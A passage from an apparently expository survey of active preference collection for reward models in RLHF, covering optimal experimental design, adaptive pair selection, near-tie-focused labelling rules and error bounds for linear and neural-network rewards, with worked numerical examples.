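The choice of pairs affects the error bound for a reward gap only through the factor √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where z is the corresponding feature difference. Zhu and colleagues note that this suggests next comparing the pair with the largest zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z. We call this quantity the pair's uncertainty score.

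Optimal design, a branch of statistics much older than language models, plans all the labels at once. Let w(z) be the share of labels that go to the pair with feature difference z, and let V(w) = Σ w(z)·zzᵀ be the resulting information matrix. A G-optimal design minimises the uncertainty score of the worst pair in the pool,

g(w) = max over z of zᵀV(w)⁻¹z.

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V(w). This minimises the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible weights, which is proportional to 1/√det V(w). Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the designs that maximise this determinant are the same ones that minimise g. They also showed that the smallest possible value of g is d, and that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs.

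The minimum worst-case score is d. For every design, the average of the uncertainty scores, weighted by the shares w, is the trace of V⁻¹V, which is d, so the worst score is at least d. A design that maximizes the determinant of V attains this bound. Moving a little of the budget to pair z changes the logarithm of the determinant at a rate of zᵀV⁻¹z − d. At the maximum this rate cannot be positive for any pair, so no pair has a score above d.

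Together with the error bound, this means that a G-optimal design limits the error in every gap in the pool to about d/(γ√n), ignoring δ. Random sampling gives no such guarantee for each pair, but when the labels are spread evenly over the pool, the average uncertainty score is d. An optimal design therefore keeps every pair's score at or below the average under random sampling. How much this helps depends on whether the unusual pairs matter.

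### A pool with one rare direction

In a pool with the same mix as the earlier example of length and accuracy, 90% of the pairs differ by one unit of a first feature and 10% by one unit of a second. If all pairs are near-ties and a share s of the n labels goes to pairs that differ in a given feature, the estimate of that feature's weight has variance 4/(sn).

| | Random sampling (90–10) | 75–25 split | Even split |
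|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first weight | 4.4/n | 5.3/n | 8/n |
| Variance of the second weight | 40/n | 16/n | 8/n |
| Average variance over the pool | 8/n | 6.4/n | 8/n |
| Largest uncertainty score, g | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Determinant of V | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The even split is both G-optimal and D-optimal. It cuts the variance in the worst direction from 40/n to 8/n. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the second weight falls from 0.20 to 0.09.

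However, the average variance over the pool is 8/n for both random sampling and the even split. If the reward model will only score pairs like those in the pool, the even split is no better on average than random sampling, and the 75–25 split is best. The case for the even split is stronger if the second feature is rare in the pool but becomes important later, for instance because policy training makes it more common. The collector can't determine which of these situations applies from Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem or the error bound.

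### Designs fixed before any labels arrive

Zhao and Jun list ten papers from 2023 to 2025 on choosing which preferences to collect, several of them based on D-optimal design. Two of the designs from 2024 choose every pair in advance.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start from a pool of prompts with several responses each. They compute an approximately optimal design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds the pair with the highest uncertainty score and shifts some of the labeling budget to it, until the highest score is close to d. Annotators then label each pair a number of times proportional to its share of the budget, and the collector fits the reward once. This suits the way companies usually hire annotators, because the collector doesn't have to wait for one answer before choosing the next question.

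Their guarantee covers the loss on the worst prompt when the policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward. If the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, the expected loss is at most of order d/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved a lower bound of order d/√n for any way of choosing n pairs from the pool, so no selection method can improve the rate in the worst case.

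The constants are much less encouraging. With 16 features, the upper bound stays above 2, the largest possible loss under these assumptions, until there are about 940,000 labels. The lower bound is more than 10,000 times smaller. The theorem also requires n to be at least d², partly because the design has to round fractional numbers of labels up. For LLaMA's 4,096 features, d² is 16.8 million. A collector would have to compress the features first, and the guarantee would then hold only if the reward were still linear in the compressed features. Scheid and colleagues reported no experiments.

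They did prove that knowing the pool in advance matters. Suppose prompts arrive one at a time and the collector must choose a pair for each before seeing the next. If every prompt except the last offers only pairs that differ in one feature, and the last offers a pair that differs in another, the collector gets only one label on the second feature. The loss on the last prompt then stays above a constant for any algorithm, however many prompts came before.

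Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, studied questions that each have a list of K answers, which an annotator ranks from best to worst. A ranking gives information about all K(K − 1)/2 pairs in the list, so a collector can't choose the pairs separately. They extended Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem to lists by adding up the uncertainty scores of all pairs in a list. The smallest possible sum for the worst list is again d. Their method, Dope, computes the D-optimal shares and draws questions at random in those proportions.

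For K = 2, the bound on the largest squared error in a gap is of order d²/n, the square of the d/√n rate above. For longer lists it has an extra factor of K⁶, which comes partly from Zhu and colleagues' bound for rankings and is probably too pessimistic. Mukherjee and colleagues also bounded the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs. Each pair adds a term that shrinks exponentially with n times the pair's squared reward gap, so pairs with nearly equal rewards account for most of the bound. The design does not use the gaps.

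They tested Dope against uniform sampling and three other methods, averaging the results over 100 runs. The table shows how many rankings Dope needed to match the lowest ranking error its closest competitor reached.

| Data | Questions and answers | Features | Dope | Closest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 questions, 4 answers each | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Nectar | 2,000 questions, 5 answers each | 100 | 150 | 500 |
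| Anthropic | 2,000 questions, 2 answers each | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

Nectar and Anthropic are public datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to each dataset and drew all the feedback from that fitted model, not from people. They also reduced 768-dimensional descriptions of the text to 10 or 6 dimensions before combining them into features. The tests show that the design can work with less than a third of the labels, a large reduction, when the reward is linear in the features the collector uses. They provide little evidence about how the design performs with other rewards.

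### Designs that choose as they go

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues argued in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail completely. Their example has N prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the responses is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights give every prompt the same large reward gap. If a random sample misses the unusual prompt and the better response wins every comparison, the estimate puts all the weight on the first feature, so the estimated reward is higher for the wrong response to the unusual prompt.

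With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, this happens at least 90% of the time and causes a loss of 9.2 units of reward on that prompt. The theorem measures loss on the worst prompt, but the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is only 0.0009. The example is therefore a good argument against random sampling when a rare kind of prompt is important, but a weak one when all prompts count equally. The example also requires far fewer labels than prompts.

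Their method, APO, chooses one comparison at a time. After each label, it refits the weights and computes an information matrix that counts each past pair in proportion to the estimated information in its label. It then selects the prompt and pair with the highest uncertainty under this matrix. The final policy uses the average of all the weight estimates. With κ = 1/γ, its loss on the worst prompt is at most of order d·√(κ/n), up to logarithmic factors and the length of the weight vector. An earlier adaptive method, which chose one of the two responses at random, has a bound proportional to κ instead of √κ.

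Das and colleagues simplified APO for their experiments with language models. The practical version selects pairs in batches and leaves out the label information because the unweighted matrix is easier to update. They say that this change does not affect the theoretical result, but it removes the adaptivity. Because the uncertainty scores now depend only on the features of the pairs already chosen, and those features stay fixed, the algorithm would select the same pairs whatever the annotators answered. It also computes the scores only once per batch, so a batch can contain many similar pairs.

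This simplified version still did well in two experiments. The first used film reviews, with GPT-2 as the language model and a sentiment classifier providing the preferences. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, selected by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. With 10% of the data, a policy trained with APO's reward model beat the policy from the best random sample by 60 to 40. The second experiment used Gemma-2b and prompts from Anthropic's dataset, with another reward model as the judge. APO again won by 60 to 40, with 2,000 labels for each method.

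The second experiment used a training pool that favoured careful selection. Of its 8,000 pairs, 4,500 had a gap between −1 and 1, 2,500 a gap between 1 and 3, and only 1,000 a larger gap. Das and colleagues chose this mixture to show why selection matters, so we can't infer from the experiment how much APO would save on an ordinary pool. In Mukherjee and colleagues' simulations, uniform sampling was about as good as APO on the synthetic and Anthropic data.

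Adaptive choice becomes harder when the items are sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements, because a policy has to produce the sequences before the collector can pick two to compare. Searching for the most informative pair of policies would be computationally intractable. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) instead draw reward weights at random from a normal distribution around the current estimate, with more spread in directions that the data cover poorly. They then train a policy on the drawn reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy.

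Their improved version collects pairs without labelling them until the determinant of the information matrix would have grown by a set factor. It then chooses pairs from this batch one by one, each time taking the pair that increases the determinant most. Since

det(V + zzᵀ) = det(V) · (1 + zᵀV⁻¹z),

this is again the pair with the highest uncertainty score. Selection stops early if the chosen pairs already give as large a determinant as labelling every pair in the batch once. Annotators can answer all the questions in a batch in parallel, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The labels affect later choices because they change the policies that produce the next batch.

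After T rounds, the total reward lost during learning is at most of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. When the basic version only explores, its final policy has a loss of order √(κd³/T), which is a factor of √d worse than APO's guarantee because it uses random draws. Batch selection is not guaranteed to save labels, because in the worst case any method with total loss of order √T needs a number of labels proportional to T. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method still reached the highest reward of the three versions tested and used significantly fewer labels. The preferences in this test came from the task's built-in reward, so the test did not include the difficulties of human judgment.

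| Design | When it chooses pairs | Do labels affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheid and colleagues | All in advance | No |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | All in advance | No |
| Das and colleagues, theory | One at a time | Yes |
| Das and colleagues, practice | In batches | No |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | In batches | Yes, through the policies |

All of these designs prefer pairs with high uncertainty scores. They differ mainly in how they deal with a large pool, with lists, or with behaviour that a policy has to generate.

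### Uneven designs without a cap on the weights

The guarantees above assume a known limit on the length of the weight vector. Without one, the estimate can be infinite even if the pairs cover every direction, as it can for a fixed list of items. Suppose annotators label 20 near-ties from the two-feature pool. A 90–10 split leaves two labels for the second feature. Half the time those two labels agree, which makes the estimated second weight infinite. With an even split, the chance of an infinite estimate for either weight is about 0.4%.

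*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) analyses the unconstrained estimate for any fixed set of pairs, however unevenly the labels are spread among them. Its examples come from surveys in which people choose between products with several attributes. Li and Xu show that a unique finite estimate exists with high probability once the number of labels exceeds a threshold that depends on the design. Under a separate condition, the estimate's error matches the best possible rate up to constant and logarithmic factors.

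Earlier results of this kind often needed more labels to apply as the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix shrank, so one poorly covered direction could make the requirement very large. Apart from some baseline conditions, Li and Xu's requirement for the total squared error depends instead on the effective rank of the inverse information matrix, usually defined as the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For the two-feature pool, the effective rank is 1.1 with the 90–10 split and 2 with the even split. A rare direction still has a large error, but it no longer raises the number of labels needed for the result to apply.

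Their lower bounds are more useful for choosing pairs. The unavoidable total error depends on the sum of the eigenvalues of the inverse information matrix, and the unavoidable error for individual pairs depends on a quantity similar to the uncertainty score. This supports the basic idea of G-optimal design, because it means the uncertainty score is not just a product of a loose upper bound. But both lower bounds use the matrix that includes label information, which suggests that the unweighted matrix is the wrong one to optimise when some pairs are much more one-sided than others.

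### What the designs leave out

The designs fixed in advance do not account for how close a pair is to a tie. How much information a label gives depends on the unknown weights, so Mukherjee and colleagues replace that amount with the same lower bound for every pair. The design then depends only on the features, and the collector can compute it before seeing any labels.

This does little harm under their assumptions. If the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, no gap exceeds 2, and label information varies only between 0.105 and 0.25. They also tried a design that adapts to the estimated weights and found no benefit for pairs. With gaps of up to 5, however, label information varies by a factor of 38. Rescaling the features to length 1 doesn't help, because the weights have to grow by the same factor to keep the gaps unchanged.

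Unweighted designs can even favour the less informative pairs. Suppose the responses in each of two pairs differ only in one feature, whose true weight is 1. They differ by 2.4 units in the first pair and by 8 in the second. The second pair adds 11 times as much to the unweighted matrix because its feature difference is larger. But the better response wins almost every comparison when the gap is 8, so a label on the second pair provides only about a twentieth as much information about the weight as a label on the first.

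The theoretical version of APO only partly corrects for this. It gives a one-sided pair less weight after annotators have labelled it, but its rule for selecting pairs does not account for how informative the next label will be. A one-sided pair can therefore keep a high uncertainty score after many labels, and the algorithm may choose it again.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the collector wants to learn. Suppose the pairs in the two-feature pool that differ in the second feature have a reward gap of 5 instead of being near-ties. To estimate both weights equally well, the collector would have to put 97% of the labels on those pairs. If only the order matters, those pairs need few labels, because one label is usually enough to order a pair with such a large gap. The remaining labels should go to the near-ties, which requires a design that uses reward gaps, such as Zhao and Jun's.

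## Nearly tied pairs: a bound that depends on the problem at hand

G-optimal design allocates labels to the pairs with the widest confidence intervals, even when it is already clear which response is better. Zhao and Jun aim only to get the sign of every reward gap in a fixed pool right, with probability at least 1 − δ, so their design also depends on where each interval lies. It prioritizes a pair whose interval runs from −0.2 to 0.3 over one whose interval runs from 1 to 5.

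### From confidence intervals to a design

Zhao and Jun take their intervals from a bound that Jun, Jain and colleagues proved in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (2020). Let M = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ, the sum over all labels of the information each one provides. The estimated gap of a pair with feature difference z then has a standard error of about √(zᵀM⁻¹z). With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

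D(z) = 2.4 · √( zᵀM⁻¹z · log(2(2 + k)/δ) )

of the true gap, where k is the number of distinct pairs with labels. For 100 distinct pairs and δ = 5%, D is 6.9 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for the usual large-sample interval. That is cautious, but earlier intervals of this kind also contained a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the weight vector.

If a collector divides n labels among the pairs in shares w, then M = n·H(w), where H(w) = Σ w(z)·p(1 − p)·zzᵀ. To guarantee the right sign for a pair, D(z) has to fall below the true gap, which takes a number of labels proportional to zᵀH(w)⁻¹z/(θ*·z)², the variance of its estimated gap divided by its squared true gap. The best shares make the largest of these ratios as small as possible:

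ρ* = min over w of max over z of zᵀH(w)⁻¹z / (θ*·z)².

G-optimal design does not divide by the gap, and doing so changes the shares of the labels considerably. If each pair differs in a feature of its own, a pair with gap g contributes 1/(p(1 − p)g²) to ρ*, and its share of the labels is proportional to this term. In the two-feature pool, the gap is 0.5 for pairs that differ in the first feature and 5 for pairs that differ in the second. As before, estimating both weights equally precisely would put 97% of the labels on the pairs with a gap of 5. The terms in ρ* are 17 for a gap of 0.5 and 6 for a gap of 5, so the new design puts 74% of the labels on the pairs with a gap of 0.5.

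Mason, Camilleri and colleagues (2021) had already used this ratio in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* to find all the points where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, such as the parts of a channel that are more than 20 metres deep. Ordering pairs is the same problem with a threshold of zero, except that each label is a binary choice instead of a noisy measurement of the function.

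Zhao and Jun describe their label bound as the first for this task that depends on the problem at hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* has a different goal, limiting the reward lost during learning, and gives a label bound of order d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest amount by which a suboptimal response falls short of the best one. Because the bound uses only the smallest gap, it is the same for a pool with one near-tie as for a pool with many.

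### Near-ties that other pairs can settle

Labeling a different pair is sometimes the best way to learn the sign of a small gap. Suppose two responses differ only by 0.1 units of a feature whose weight is 1, so their gap is 0.1. If the pool also contains a pair that differs by a full unit of the same feature, labeling that pair provides 79 times as much information about the weight, and the sign of the weight determines which response is better in both pairs.

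Two responses can also be nearly tied because their strengths cancel. Suppose one is better by a unit of a feature with weight 1, and the other by a unit of a feature with weight 0.9. The gap is again 0.1, but now a label comparing the two directly is about five times as informative as a label on a pair that differs in only one of the two features. Unlike a rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, the matrix H(w) accounts for both situations because it pools the information from all pairs.

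### The phased algorithm

The ideal shares depend on the true gaps, which the collector doesn't know, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm estimates the gaps in rounds. The precision ε starts at 1 and halves each round.

1. Label pairs in the proportions of a G-optimal design and fit the weights. This is the warm-up.
2. Mark every pair in the pool as undecided.
3. Use the latest estimate to approximate H(w). Find the shares that bring the error of every undecided pair below ε with the fewest labels, subject to a minimum precision for all pairs in the pool.
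4. Collect those labels and fit the weights to this round's labels alone.
5. Mark a pair as decided if its estimated gap is more than ε from zero. Halve ε and return to step 3 until no pair is undecided.
6. Label all the pairs from steps 3 to 5 again, as many times as before, and fit the final reward model to the new labels.

With high probability, every undecided pair's estimate is within ε of its true gap in each round. A decided pair therefore has the right sign, and any pair with a true gap above 2ε becomes decided. In a pool with gaps of 3, 0.8 and 0.1, the pair with gap 3 drops out in the first round, the 0.8 pair by the third and the 0.1 pair by the sixth. Each halving of ε requires four times as many comparisons per pair, but fewer pairs remain.

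The relabelling in step 6 is necessary because the interval D(z) is valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels used in the fit. Each round meets this condition, since its pairs depend only on earlier labels, but the data pooled across rounds do not. Other intervals allow for adaptive choice, but Jun and colleagues note that they are wider by a factor of about √d. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the width, so using these intervals would take about d times as many labels, while relabelling only doubles the number collected in the rounds.

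Zhao and Jun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm orders every pair correctly and uses at most a constant times

ℓ*·Λ·(ρ* + ρ₀) + dKΛ/κ₀ + ℓ*·d²

labels. Here ℓ* = ⌈log₂(4/Δ)⌉ is the number of rounds for a smallest gap of Δ, and Λ is a logarithmic factor that depends on δ and the size of the pool. The second term is the warm-up, where κ₀ is the smallest label information of any pair, and the last comes from rounding shares to whole labels. The quantity K = 64(d·log 6 + log((2 + k)/δ)) sets the minimum precision in step 3: the interval formula holds only if zᵀM⁻¹z is at most 1/K for every labelled pair. The cost of meeting this condition is ρ₀, which is 3K times the smallest achievable value of max zᵀH(w)⁻¹z.

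These additional terms can cancel the benefit of the new design. With 100 features and δ = 5%, K is about 12,000, and the minimum precision determines the shares until ε falls below 0.022. If the smallest gap in the pool is 0.1, the algorithm stops before ε gets that small. In every round it would use the shares of a G-optimal design weighted by label information, and the gaps would not directly affect which pairs it labels. A version that follows the proof exactly would therefore prioritise near-ties only when they are extremely close.

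### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also propose a much simpler rule that avoids both the optimisation and the warm-up. After each label, the collector refits the weights and labels the pair with the largest value of

D(z) − |θ̂·z|,

the half-width of the interval minus the absolute estimated gap. This is the amount by which D would have to shrink before the interval excluded zero. For the interval from 1 to 5 it is 2 − 3 = −1, and for the interval from −0.2 to 0.3 it is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, so the rule picks the second pair.

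To compare this with G-optimal selection, Zhao and Jun use a pool of d pairs, each differing in its own feature. The gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small ε. The selection rule in Das and colleagues' theory always picks the pair with the widest interval. Since the widths here depend almost entirely on how many labels each pair has, that rule spreads the labels nearly evenly. The last pair needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, and by the time it has them, every other pair has about as many, so the total is on the order of d/ε².

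The new rule stops labelling a pair once its interval excludes zero. The d − 1 easy pairs need a constant number of labels each, and the nearly tied pair needs on the order of 1/ε², so the total is of order d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If we include label information, the figures are about 900 and 51,000, which is a similar ratio.

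The saving depends on near-ties being rare. If 50 of the 100 pairs had a gap of 0.1, the new rule would need about 20,300 labels and the old one 45,500, by the same calculation. If all 100 did, there would be no saving. Zhao and Jun prove a label bound for the greedy rule only in this example, so the rule has no guarantee for pools in which pairs share features.

### How close ρ* is to the best possible

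Zhao and Jun also derive a lower bound on the number of labels. A reliable method must collect enough evidence to rule out every alternative weight vector that would reverse at least one preference in the pool. The average evidence from a label on a pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities under the true weights and those under the alternative. Let T be the reciprocal of the average evidence per label against the hardest alternative to rule out, when labels are divided among the pairs to make that average as large as possible. Any method that gets every sign right with probability at least 1 − δ on all such problems needs at least T·log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average.

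If all true gaps are between −B and B, then

T ≥ 8κ_B·ρ*,

where κ_B is the label information at a gap of B. To prove this, Zhao and Jun take the pair with the largest ratio in ρ* and find the smallest change in the weights, as measured by H(w), that reverses it. The evidence against such a change is at most an eighth of the average squared change in the gaps. H(w) multiplies the squared changes by p(1 − p), which can be as small as κ_B, so ρ* can exceed T by a factor of up to 1/(8κ_B).

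This factor is about 1.2 if all gaps are within 2 and about 19 if they are within 5. The table shows where the mismatch comes from, again for pairs that each differ in a separate feature. The two bounds have different constants and logarithms, so only their changes from row to row are comparable.

| Reward gap | Chance the better response wins | Term in ρ* | Term in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 401 | 801 |
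| 0.5 | 62% | 17 | 33 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 47 | 1.4 |

For gaps up to 2, the values in the columns fall together as the gap grows. Beyond that, the term in ρ* rises again because label information shrinks faster than the squared gap grows. The design would give a pair with a gap of 8 almost three times as many labels as a pair with a gap of 0.5, although one or two labels are enough to order the pair with a gap of 8. This happens because the intervals treat uncertainty about the size of a large gap as uncertainty about its sign. The lower bound supports concentrating on near-ties, but not the extra labels for very one-sided pairs. It also concerns only the ρ* term, so it does not show whether the warm-up and minimum precision are necessary.

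### Tests on real and simulated preferences

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of judgments about helpful and harmless responses. They trained a linear reward on text representations from Gemma 2, a small language model that they left unchanged. They compared the rule with random sampling, APO, D-optimal design and two standard active learning methods, uncertainty sampling and selective sampling. Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap. Selective sampling goes through the pool in random order and takes the first pair whose lower confidence limit is below a threshold. Each method chose pairs in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

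The greedy rule consistently had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and ended about as accurate as the greedy rule. This fits the formula, which combines how wide the interval is with how close the estimate is to zero. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design stalled because it ignores the labels, although the version they describe does use them to estimate label information.

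In a second test, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each reward model picked the best of the eight. Two larger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored the choices. The greedy rule scored higher than all five competitors at three labelling budgets with both judges, though some of the confidence intervals include zero. Its lead was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design. Zhao and Jun report each lead as a percentage of what the competitor gains over picking a response at random. If a competitor's choices score 0.10 above random and the greedy rule's score 0.12 above, the lead is 20%, so a large percentage can reflect a small difference in quality.

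The simulation of the phased algorithm used 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty easy pairs had absolute gaps between 0.61 and 1, and each had its own random direction. The 40 hard pairs had gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09, so the better response would win only 51% to 52% of the time. Their feature differences were short and shared a single direction apart from their component along the true weights. The score was the share of pairs whose estimated gap exceeded an approximate interval width. The phased algorithm scored higher than the five other methods at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did by far the worst because it kept labelling the hard pairs and left many of the easy ones with wide intervals.

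This experiment used a practical version of the algorithm with a warm-up of 75 labels, whereas the warm-up in the theorem would take more than six million for the same pool at δ = 5%. The practical version also reduced ε more slowly and used all labels in every fit, without the final relabelling. The simulation therefore supports the design objective but doesn't test the version of the algorithm that has the guarantee. The measure also rewards narrow intervals directly, and Zhao and Jun do not report how many signs each method got right.

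### Exact ties, repeated labels and imperfect features

The guarantee requires every gap in the pool to be nonzero. For an exact tie, the algorithm would never stop, and for a gap of 0.01 the term in ρ* is about 40,000. In the pool of 100 pairs from the greedy example, the one near-tie gets 44% of the labels under the ideal shares, although choosing the worse response there loses only 0.1 units of reward. Mason and colleagues avoid this problem with a tolerance. Their algorithm treats any gap below the tolerance as equal to the tolerance, and stops once the precision is good enough. With a tolerance of 0.25, the near-tie's term would fall from 401 to 64. The same stopping rule would work for pairs of responses if the collector can accept mistakes on near-ties.

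The collector also has to know a lower limit on label information to set the length of the warm-up. A cautious guess makes the warm-up longer. For example, allowing for gaps of up to 5 when none exceeds 2 makes it about 16 times as long. Some extra labeling of this kind may be unavoidable. Jun and colleagues proved that finding the single best item can require a number of labels that grows with the reciprocal of the smallest label information, even when the gaps are large. Their proof does not cover ordering every pair.

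The theory assumes that a collector can ask about the same pair many times and get independent answers with the same probabilities. Both the final relabelling and the hundreds of labels on a single near-tie depend on this assumption. An annotator who remembers the previous answer would violate it, and people may be less consistent on close pairs than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Anthropic's dataset has one fixed label for each pair, so the tests on it couldn't cover repeated labels.

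The guarantee also covers only pairs in the pool. A language model's new responses can form near-ties in directions that the collector did not need to measure for the pool. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

The assumption that rewards are linear matters particularly here because small errors in the features can reverse small gaps. Mason and colleagues analysed this problem for direct measurements of a function that differs from a linear one by at most h. Under their guarantee, the algorithm can fail to classify points within 4h(2 + √d) of the threshold, however many measurements it takes. With d = 100 features and h = 0.01, that distance is 0.48, almost five times the gap between the nearly tied pair in the greedy example.

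## Neural network rewards: a bound that shrinks to zero and a rule for collecting data

The guarantees for unseen responses have so far assumed that the reward is linear in fixed features. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights that combine them. Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to such rewards, but part of it stays the same size however many comparisons the annotators make. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved a bound that shrinks to zero and derived a rule for choosing comparisons from it. (The paper's header gives the date as March 2025, but the journal lists it under 2026.)

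### Gradients instead of features

Let θ now stand for all d parameters of the network, and gᵢ(θ) for the reward gap that the network assigns to the i-th pair. If the parameters change by a small vector v, the gap changes by about zᵢ·v, where zᵢ is the gradient of gᵢ. For a linear reward, this gradient is the feature difference. The information matrix therefore has the same form as in the linear case, but it now depends on θ, so we write it as Σ(θ).

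In one of Chen and colleagues' test problems, each item has two properties, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1, and its reward is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₁θ₂x₁x₂. The true parameters are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1.1. The reward's gradient with respect to the parameters is (1 + θ₂, 1 + θ₁) for the item (1, 1) and always zero for (0, 0). If both parameters are near zero, the gradient for (1, 1) is close to (1, 1), and comparing the two items gives about equal information about each parameter. At the true parameters it is (−0.1, 2), so the same comparison gives almost no information about θ₁. A collector therefore needs a rough estimate of the parameters to know how informative a comparison will be about each one.

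### The floor in the older bound

Write b₁ for the largest possible length of the reward's gradient and b₂ for the largest possible size of its matrix of second derivatives, which is zero for a linear reward. As before, γ is the smallest label information of any pair and B is the largest allowed length of the parameter vector. With probability at least 1 − δ, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error norm is

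C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + b₂/γ + b₁b₂B)B² ).

The terms with b₂ do not contain n, so collecting more comparisons does not shrink them. Suppose there are 10 parameters, b₁ = B = 1, b₂ = 0.1 and no gap exceeds 2. With δ = 5% and λ = 0, the bound is 1.08C after 10,000 comparisons and 1.03C after infinitely many. Zhu and colleagues left open how to get a bound that shrinks to zero for nonlinear rewards.

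The floor comes from the curvature of the loss. For a nonlinear reward, the average negative log-likelihood has the second-derivative matrix

(1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ − (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − pᵢ)∇²gᵢ,

where aᵢ is the label, pᵢ is the predicted chance of a 1, and ∇²gᵢ holds the second derivatives of the gap. The first sum is the familiar information matrix weighted by label information. The second sum is new, and it can cancel some of the curvature that the proof relies on. Zhu and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which every aᵢ − pᵢ is as large as possible and all the terms point the same way. That allowance is the same for ten labels as for ten million.

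### How the new proof removes it

At the true parameters, aᵢ − pᵢ has mean zero, so the terms of the second sum mostly cancel and their average shrinks as 1/√n. But the proof requires the curvature at a point between the true and the estimated parameters. That point depends on the labels, so aᵢ − pᵢ need not have mean zero there.

Chen and colleagues split the second sum into its value at the true parameters and the change from there to the intermediate point. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random terms can be from its mean, bounds each of the d² entries of the first part by a multiple of 1/√n. The second part is at most proportional to the estimation error if the second derivatives change smoothly. In a simulation averaged over 100 runs, the whole sum also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

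The result is a quadratic inequality for the error norm x:

a₂x² − a₁x + a₀ ≥ 0.

Let α be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ at the true parameters, c₁ the largest single second derivative of the reward, and c₂ a limit on how fast the second derivatives change. With λ = 0, the coefficients are

a₀ = √( (d + 2√(d·log(2/δ)) + 2·log(2/δ)) / n ),

a₁ = γ − (d·c₁/α)·√(8·log(2d²/δ)/n),

a₂ = (8γb₁b₂ + b₁c₁d + 2c₂d) / α^(3/2).

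Here a₀ measures the noise in the labels, a₁ the curvature that remains after the correction, and a₂ the nonlinearity of the reward. If n is large enough, the quadratic has two roots, and the error must lie below the smaller root or above the larger one. Theorem 1 rules out the second possibility by assuming that B is small. The guarantee is then

x ≤ ( a₁ − √(a₁² − 4a₀a₂) ) / (2a₂),

which is close to a₀/γ for very large n and so goes to zero as 1/√n.

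The published proof leaves out a factor of one half in the curvature step, but it also allows for twice as much label noise as necessary. The two slips cancel, so the formula is still correct.

### The linear case in numbers

For a linear reward, a₂ is zero and the bound is a₀/γ. With 10 parameters, δ = 5% and 10,000 comparisons, a₀ is 0.054. If reward gaps stay within 2, γ is 0.105 and the error norm, a root-mean-square error in reward gaps, is at most 0.52. If the gaps reach 5, γ is 0.0066 and the bound is 8.2. Even without the bound, the error norm can't exceed 10 when both the true and the estimated gaps lie between −5 and 5. Lowering the bound from 8.2 to 0.52 would take about 2.5 million comparisons.

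For linear rewards, this bound differs from the older one only in its constant. Chen and colleagues point out that Zhu and colleagues' linear bound contains the term λB², which does not vanish if λ is a fixed positive number. But λ can be chosen freely, and Zhu and colleagues recommend making it proportional to 1/n, which makes their bound vanish at the same rate as the new one. They also allow λ = 0 when the information matrix is invertible.

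With a fixed positive λ, the new bound can be looser because it grows by a factor of (λ + α)/α, which is 11 when λ is 0.01 and α is 0.001.

### The conditions for nonlinear rewards

The nonlinear theorem removes the floor, but its conditions are strict. With the same 10 parameters, gaps within 2, b₁ = 1, and b₂, c₁ and c₂ all equal to 0.1, the reward is only mildly curved. Each gradient difference has length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 4 and the smallest of the 10 can't exceed 0.4. Even at α = 0.4, the quadratic has no real roots until n reaches about 600 million, so the theorem provides no guarantee for smaller n.

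The limit on B is even stricter. In this example, the parameter vector must be shorter than about 0.002. Any two allowed settings of the parameters then give reward gaps that differ by less than 0.009, so the collector would have to know every gap to within 0.009 before asking for any comparisons.

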